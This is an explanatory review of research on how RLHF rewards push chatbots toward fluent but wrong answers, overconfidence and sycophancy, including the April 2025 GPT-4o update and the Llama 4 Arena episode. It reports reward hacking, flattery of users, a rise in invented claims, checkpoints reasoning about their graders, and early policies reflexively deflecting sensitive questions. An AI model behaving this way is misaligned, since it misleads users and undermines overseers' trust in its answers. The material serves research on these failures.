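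| What the assistant knew | Said the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. These estimates changed much less than its claims did. This suggests that the trained model had become less likely to report accurately whether the feature was present, even though it had mostly retained that information.

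That makes the result quite different from the one on QuALITY, where the policy often couldn't know the right answer. Here the policy had the facts, but it earned a high reward for satisfying the user immediately, whether or not its claim was true. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to raters having almost no chance of spotting the mistake. Giving the policy more facts wouldn't help unless the feedback also depended on them, for instance if users rated their satisfaction after the product arrived.

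*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows the same pressure without a preference reward, in Qwen3 models rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the average shift against a stubborn listener rose from 0.37 to 0.86. In one set of tests, based on cases from London's Old Bailey court, the model went from making up about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. These results show how quickly false claims can increase when they raise the reward and nothing penalizes them, but the numbers don't carry over to RLHF, because ordinary raters aren't asked how far an answer changed their minds.

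The effect on ordinary factual writing seems to be smaller. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), 61.9% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers were incorrect before training. Reinforcement learning with a general-purpose language model as the judge raised this to 65.4%, while a reward based on checking answers against retrieved documents lowered it to 37.5%. The model could evidently learn to make fewer errors when its reward depended on accuracy. The increase under the general-purpose judge was only 3.5 points, though, and that judge was not a reward model trained on human choices.

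Mislabeled pairs can also affect DPO. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) marked each answer in a preference dataset as factual or not, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers wherever the less factual one had been chosen. They also added answers with invented errors and gave more weight to pairs that clearly differed in accuracy. With these changes, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the labels rather than from adding new errors to fill a coverage gap.

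### Why a more accurate reward model may not help

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that more accurate reward models often didn't produce better policies, which is surprising if reward models' mistakes cause these problems. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models from different points in training. The reward models for factuality ranged from 64% to 77% accuracy, and the best policies came from those of moderate accuracy. The same was true for relevance and completeness.

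Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but they didn't test this directly. They also used other reward models to grade the policies, and the one for factuality was only 78% accurate, so a policy may have scored well without being more truthful. The experiment used one dataset and language models that were small even in 2024.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a policy's likely answers all get nearly the same reward, it has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt. They prove that the time needed to improve by a given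 amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

Suppose a policy gives the long, wrong sunlight answer 10% of the time and the short, correct one otherwise. If one reward model scores the correct answer 0.8 points higher, the reward variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8², or about 0.058. If another scores it only 0.08 points higher, the variance is a hundred times smaller, and the minimum training time is about 4.6 times as long. Both reward models rank the two answers correctly, so they get the same score on an accuracy test.

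The researchers tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. They made one perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. It improved the language model more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked only about 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, an ordinary reward model even worked better than the true reward. The advantage disappeared with longer training because true quality leveled off sooner under the ordinary reward models and could start to fall.

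Accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues found that variance and accuracy together predicted the gain in true reward better than either did alone. In another test, training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's score the most, but did not produce the best policy because the reward model was inaccurate. In best-of-n, where only the ranking counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

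In the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model scored the correct sentence above its wrong version, but an extra clause raised the score by far more than that difference. A policy trained on those scores would gain far more from adding clauses than from getting the physics right.

The choice of answers in an accuracy test also matters. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on existing UltraFeedback answers and another only on answers from the policy they were about to train. The UltraFeedback model was more accurate on UltraFeedback answers (76% against 63%) but less accurate on the policy's own (59% against 66%). Reward models like the UltraFeedback one tended to train policies poorly, and their scores often kept rising after the true reward had begun to fall.

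## Evidence from released chatbots

Commercial developers seldom publish their reward models or the data used to train them, so outsiders usually have to infer what the reward models favor from a chatbot's behavior. OpenAI has published some measurements from before and after RLHF, and it has traced two faults in ChatGPT at least partly to particular rewards. Votes on the Chatbot Arena show what its visitors prefer.

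### InstructGPT and GPT-4 before and after training

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in 2022, it compared GPT-3 with a supervised fine-tuned version and with the final model, which was also trained with RLHF. One test used tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time, the fine-tuned version 8% and the final model 17%. RLHF seems to have undone part of the improvement from fine-tuning. But the final model did better on TruthfulQA, scoring 41% compared with 21% for the fine-tuned version.

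The comparison with the fine-tuned version is better evidence about RLHF than the comparison with GPT-3, which also includes the effect of the written examples. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the final stage mixed in some ordinary next-word training, and any increase in answer length would have given the model more chances to invent something. OpenAI also didn't publish the scores its reward model gave to invented and accurate details.

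The 2023 GPT-4 technical report measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after.

This could happen even if the reward model had no preference for polished writing. Suppose a model gives its favored option a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If the reward model always scores that option 0.5 points higher than the only alternative, the optimal policy with β = 0.2 raises the probability to about 95% but is still right only 60% of the time. The GPT-4 result also concerns the probabilities of answer letters, not how confident the model's prose sounds, and GPT-4's post-training included more than RLHF.

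### Style control on the Chatbot Arena

The Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, with one strength score for each chatbot. A chatbot that writes long, heavily formatted answers may get a high score partly for that reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that then ran the site, added four style differences to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

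Here s_A and s_B are the two chatbots' strengths. The z terms measure how much the answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ terms are the weights that the regression gives to those differences. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that a given difference matters less between long answers. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The researchers then normalized these values to make the weights comparable.

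Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. When the researchers left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

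| Chatbot | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, so the regression may attribute some of the benefit of good reasoning to length. The adjusted strength score also still measures voters' approval, so it stays too high if they miss a chatbot's mistakes.

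Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emojis and tone. A language model classified the tone of each chatbot's answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Neutral here means calm, factual and straightforward, which fits "About eight minutes and twenty seconds" well. But cheerful answers may also be better answers, and the win rates don't separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

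### Llama 4 on the Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena ranking that belonged to a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. The released version entered in 32nd place. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons.

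In those comparisons, The Decoder found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Style control lowered its rank by only three places, so it doesn't explain most of the drop to 32nd. Emojis and tone may explain some of the rest, because the model fell when the site controlled for those too. The two versions could also differ in substance. Ranks exaggerate small differences as well. The Decoder notes that score gaps were often marginal and that an older Qwen model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

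Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview excerpted by Willison that tuning a version of Llama 4 to reach the top of the leaderboard had been relatively easy, and that the released model had no such tuning. Llama 4 is therefore good evidence that a developer can raise approval on purpose, but it doesn't show whether Meta used a reward model, DPO, hand-picked examples or a choice among several candidates. The size of the gain from training on Arena data is also disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper critical of the site, put it at 112%, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the experiment used a fixed benchmark of 500 items.

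This evidence doesn't show whether the winning answers were wrong, but Surge AI, a company that sells expert data labeling, has published several Arena votes in which they were. In one, a visitor chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, a difference the losing answer had pointed out. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* that the losing answer had placed correctly.

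Two more examples come from Surge AI's launch of a rival leaderboard. One user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years, which would require multiplying the money about 25-fold every year. The winning answer gave a plan with sample portfolios and a growth table, while the losing one called the goal mathematically impossible. Another user asked for the top five companies to work for. The winning answer gave made-up rankings in neat bullet points, and the losing one gave a correct list in plain prose.

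These four votes are the closest match in public data to a fluent wrong answer beating a plain correct one. The company doesn't say that any of them came from the Llama 4 comparisons, and it chose them to make a case against a competitor. It also says it disagreed with 52% of 500 votes, but doesn't explain how it picked or judged those votes. If every vote named a winner, picking winners at random would produce about the same rate of disagreement, so the sample may have contained unusually many close calls or ties.

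Some votes are careless. MIT News reported in February 2026 that removing 83 of 2,575 evaluations from one set of rankings changed which model came first, and that many of the influential votes looked like user error. Such errors only add noise unless they mostly favor one kind of answer. Someone could check this with the published Llama 4 comparisons by marking both answers to each factual question and counting how often the more decorated one won despite being wrong.

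### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

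OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its fuller account published on May 2, 2025, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added another signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

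A weighted sum shows how this could work. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.25. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or said how it turned thumbs ratings into a reward.

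Unlike the comparisons described so far, thumbs ratings come from users who see one answer and no alternative. The person rating is also the one who asked the question, which Shapira and colleagues expect to make sycophancy worse. Still, OpenAI says these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI also used side-by-side votes from users in training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, describes a method that OpenAI staff called "local user preference optimization", which drew on comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on these votes did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. This would be expected if the training mostly improved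 presentation, though conversational quality can also improve without any gain in science.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its offline tests covered math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small group of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Because this trial also measured approval, it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to win approval through sycophancy.

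In a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users in the trial preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it seemed off and was too eager to validate people. OpenAI released it anyway because the user data looked good, and later called that decision wrong.

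This is the best-documented case of a preference reward going wrong in a major chatbot, but the cause isn't certain. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI itself is more cautious, calling this an early assessment and saying that several changes may have contributed. Neither account describes the direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same. Chief executive Sam Altman described the March version that OpenAI restored as too sycophantic as well, so the changes made in April can't be the whole explanation.

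The link to wrong answers is even weaker. Praising a bad business idea is poor judgment, and reinforcing someone's anger can do harm without any false statement. Flattery is sometimes also false, as when ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, a case Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. But they report such conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, not just in the few days when HH was available. OpenAI reported no change in ChatGPT's factual error rate for those days.

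Afterward, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let some users try new versions early. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial users liked the model. Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases, so the April update might have gone ahead even if they had shown more false answers. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder.

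### Disclosures in 2026

The clearest published case of a released model's habit being traced to a reward is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". After GPT-5.1 came out, the word became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

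This evidence is stronger than what OpenAI offered for GPT-4o because it compares answers to the same task, although those answers could still differ in other ways, such as playfulness. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins also increased without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but that model used the words even more often than GPT-5.4 because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

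If a model were rewarded for sounding confident in one kind of conversation, the habit could spread, as the goblin mentions did, to questions where confidence isn't justified. Removing the reward would not remove the habit from examples the model had already written. The comparison is limited, though, because mentioning goblins isn't a factual error, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on human preferences or from a language model following written criteria.

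According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, training checkpoints of several leading models now also reason explicitly about how they will be graded, without special prompting. The post cites system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a preview of GPT-5.6. Such a model might infer that a grader favors confident answers instead of discovering this by trial and error. However, a model can also reason about a grader that lacks this flaw, and a grader that checks facts would give the model a reason to get them right.

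## Experiments that change the data or the reward

Researchers can retrain smaller models with one part of the process changed, which outsiders can't do with a released chatbot. Each attempted fix then also tests a suspected cause. For example, if raters catch more errors when they have better evidence, lack of evidence was one reason they missed them. This holds only if the fix changes little else, and a failed fix doesn't rule out the cause, because the fix may have been too weak.

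### Helping raters find mistakes

A preference label records which answer a person preferred, but not which sentences were false. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, instead asked workers to read a model's answer alongside source passages and mark irrelevant phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable facts, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, then used PPO to train a small policy on a weighted sum of the three rewards.

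The same workers marked errors in answers and chose between pairs of answers, and each task took about six minutes per question. The factuality reward model flagged errors in 25.1% of the policy's sentences before reinforcement learning, 21.9% after training on preferences and 18.4% after training on the marked errors. Workers who checked 200 test questions by hand found the same order, which is evidence that the policy hadn't just learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

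The clearest result came from removing the factuality reward and keeping the other two. On a separate set of questions, 26.5% of sentences were flagged before reinforcement learning, 17.5% after training with all three rewards, and 36.0% after training without the factuality reward. Without that reward, the policy learned to give short, direct answers without using the passages, and its answers included made-up claims. They were less accurate than before training.

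Marking errors helps only if raters notice them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of other models' answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, so the researchers knew which errors to look for. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and CriticGPT learned from those rankings through RLHF.

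CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also raised more false alarms, including reports of bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it had a lower false alarm rate than CriticGPT alone, but a higher one than people working alone.

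McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, so some of the gap may reflect worse answers rather than better checking. The researchers did not train a policy on the assisted ratings, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

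How much help raters should get depends on whether the AI is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, collected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

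Showing raters only the search results and quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters therefore made some errors because they lacked evidence, and showing them a conclusion along with the evidence led to others.

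Raters also improved with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem across 3,957 questions on facts, reasoning, deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three raters worked without help, with three possible answers and reasons for them, or with the question split into smaller parts, most of which the AI had already filled in.

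| Measure | Without help | Three possible answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy when Claude Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Accuracy when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans detected | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With AI help, raters' overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans, so the help made them more accepting in general. The comparison was observational, and the assistants could not search the web, which probably hurt accuracy on factual questions. Even so, it shows how AI help could make labels worse for training a reward model, because assisted raters tend to repeat the assistant's mistakes, whereas unaided raters make varied mistakes that partly cancel out.

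### Comparisons between better answers

Better raters can't fill gaps in the data if they aren't shown the missing comparisons. In its 2022 RLHF project, Anthropic tried to keep the comparison data up to date as the policy changed. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. As a check, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first model only. The two models' scores agreed at first, but the second model's scores later fell below the first's. The policies had apparently learned to produce answers that the first model overrated.

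Their remedy was iterated online training. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added those comparisons to the data, trained a new reward model and policy, and repeated the process. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the new comparisons, but it had also been trained on about 20% more data with better settings. For a fair test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between answers from early models. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 between answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 between answers from the online policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy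 trained on the mixture, so the kind of comparison mattered as well as the number.

The new comparisons were also harder. The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between early answers, 70% between best-of-several answers and 67% between online answers. If the reward model were perfect and all pairs within each set were equally difficult, the Bradley-Terry formula would give an average score gap of 1.05 for the early answers and 0.71 for the online answers.

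Harder comparisons matter because easy ones teach a reward model little about close calls. If one answer is coherent and the other rambles, the reward model can pick the winner just by preferring tidy writing. When both are tidy, it has to find some other difference, which may be an error. Tidy answers are also what a trained policy writes. However, raters find close calls harder too. In the audit by Liu, Yi and colleagues, GPT-4 disagreed with far more of the labels on later models' answers, so some of the drop to 67% probably reflects noisier labels.

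In the same project, a gap in the data led early policies to respond to almost any sensitive question by urging the user to seek professional help. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in the harmlessness comparisons, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few good examples of how to handle a difficult request. Training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

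The equal-data experiment measured crowdworkers' approval rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that the policy they preferred made fewer errors. Online comparisons also come from a policy that already writes in a style its reward model scores highly, so they may contain few plain, correct answers. Adding more of these answers probably requires writing comparison pairs on purpose, as Rosset and colleagues did with corrupted facts and Bharadwaj and colleagues did with unwanted styles.

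### Confidence as a shortcut

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor expressions of confidence regardless of the answer's quality. They first had language models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10, both before and after preference training. The ratings varied widely before training but were mostly high after training with PPO or DPO.

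To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High ratings were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were random numbers from 0 to 3. When the two answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher rating, even if both were copies of the bad answer from the original pair. When the bad answer had a high rating and the good one a low rating, the models scored the bad answer higher much more often than before.

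The text was identical, so neither quality nor length can explain the preference. But answers in ordinary training data seldom end with a number expressing confidence. The result fits Fein and colleagues' finding that hedging phrases lower the scores of correct answers.

The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. The researchers made four versions of each preference pair, giving both the chosen and the rejected answer a high and a low confidence rating. They then trained an existing reward model further with this loss:

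loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log sigmoid(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term of the loss rewards confidence in chosen answers, and the second rewards doubt about rejected ones. The loss never compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, so that ranking depends on the earlier training. The data consisted of about 2,500 pairs from each of 12 public datasets. Where possible, the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in quality, because two math solutions can reach the same correct answer by different methods.

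The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence line, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent scores. Confidence raises the reward of an answer that scores above average and lowers the reward of one that scores below it.

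The researchers measured calibration as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without showing its reasoning.

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
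| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Ordinary PPO made calibration worse only on GSM8K here, although Leng and colleagues conclude that it does so in general. Comparing PPO with confidence prompts to PPO-M is more useful because only the reward model differed. In both, the policy had to give a confidence rating on some training prompts. Correcting the reward model reduced the gap on all four tests, which is good evidence that the reward had been causing overconfidence.

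The correction had much less effect on accuracy. Compared with PPO with confidence prompts, PPO-M raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 44.1% to 47.0%, but slightly lowered it on SciQ and CommonsenseQA. On these tests, PPO-M's policy rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from lower ratings across the board. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 has no gap between confidence and accuracy, even though its ratings can't be used to find its mistakes.

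The method also works with DPO. Adding the same confidence terms to DPO's loss for a Mistral model reduced the gap on TruthfulQA to 10.4 points, compared with 21.2 for ordinary DPO on the same data, but increased it on SciQ from 1.5 to 9.7.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C uses an answer key, which saves the work of making one, but errors in the existing labels and scores carry over. If the running average is 1.5 and the policy states 90% confidence in both sunlight answers, PPO-C raises the long, wrong answer's reward from 2.0 to 2.4 and lowers the short, correct one's from 1.2 to 0.96, so the wrong answer's lead grows from 0.8 to 1.44. The running average also mixes scores from different prompts, although preference data don't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another.

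### When the pressure moves to another feature

Removing one shortcut can make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a simple length penalty. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model, using

reward = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs at each setting.

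| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same with the penalty, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the repair had worked.

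A likely reason is that caveats add length. With λ at 8, dropping a ten-token phrase such as "I'm not certain, but the most likely answer is" raises the score by 0.8 points, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. But confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so the extra confidence may not explain the whole loss. The penalty was also a fixed amount rather than an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length, so it may have removed useful content too. Penalizing length and unwarranted confidence together would help separate these explanations.

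Length may also be related to sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

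Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect this kind of substitution. A typical correction estimates how strongly the score depends on length in the test data, then subtracts that amount:

corrected score = r − g × length

By construction, the corrected score no longer depends on length in those data. But the result of training also depends on the answers the policy tends to write. Suppose one policy's short answers are usually careful and another's usually leave out caveats. The same correction could make the first policy concise and the second overconfident, with identical reward model test results. The proof constructs four such cases, and the problem remains even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Detecting substitution requires comparing policies trained with and without the correction, and measuring other features as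 well as the one being corrected.

The researchers also retested published corrections on five reward models. One length correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training, all four of the newer reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. When choosing among several solutions to school math problems, one corrected model chose correct solutions 3.6 percentage points less often. Fein and colleagues' method of subtracting a direction did better and still improved results on four of the five reward models.

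Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. Tests of twelve repairs showed that the trained policy or selected answers improved, but didn't track a full set of other features. Those repairs may still have worked, but their tests could have missed substitution.

### Reward models that reason or look things up

When a reward model can't tell which answer is right, removing shortcuts leaves it with little to go on. One remedy is to have it write out its reasoning before choosing. The math results on *Long-form RewardBench* suggest that this can help. Still, a reward model can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains a reward model to write critiques, therefore compares those critiques with the reasons that people gave for their choices:

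F1 = 2 × (matching points) / (points in the critique + points in the human reasons)

If a critique makes six points, the human reasons contain four, and three match, the score is 0.6. This score can expose a model that picks the right answer because of its layout, but it measures agreement with raters, so a critique isn't penalized for missing an error that the raters also missed.

A model can write a critique and still miss the error. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a language model solved math problems and assessed its own work. After learning only from examples, it accepted 98.8% of its correct answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. If half of its answers were wrong, its approval would raise the chance that an answer was right from 50% to only 53%. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps (as labeled by GPT-5-mini) that it caught from 31.6%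 to 57.3%. But the researchers found no robust gains when they used the critiques themselves to reward each step.

Another remedy is to check claims against documents. The simplest such reward is the share of an answer's claims that are true. The long sunlight answer gets the distance, the speed of light and the 500 seconds right and only its conclusion wrong, so it would score 75%, while the short answer would score 100%. This reward ranks the two correctly, but it also encourages a policy to make one safe claim and stop. The version that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses as a baseline therefore also rewards detail and relevance.

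Rewarding detail can make the wrong answer score higher than the correct one again. Suppose each true claim earns an extra 0.1 points. The short answer now scores 1.1. If the long answer adds six more true facts about light, nine of its ten claims are true and it scores 1.8, though it still gets the travel time wrong. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a policy could earn a high factuality reward with detailed, accurate statements that have little to do with the question, and adds a relevance term to prevent this. That term might not help in this example, because every extra fact is relevant.

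*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives no partial credit. The researchers collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question, and a language model compared the policy's whole answer with the most relevant excerpts. An answer scored 0 if it contradicted them anywhere and 1 otherwise, so extra facts couldn't make up for the sunlight mistake. This reward greatly reduced the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the reduction didn't come simply from writing less.

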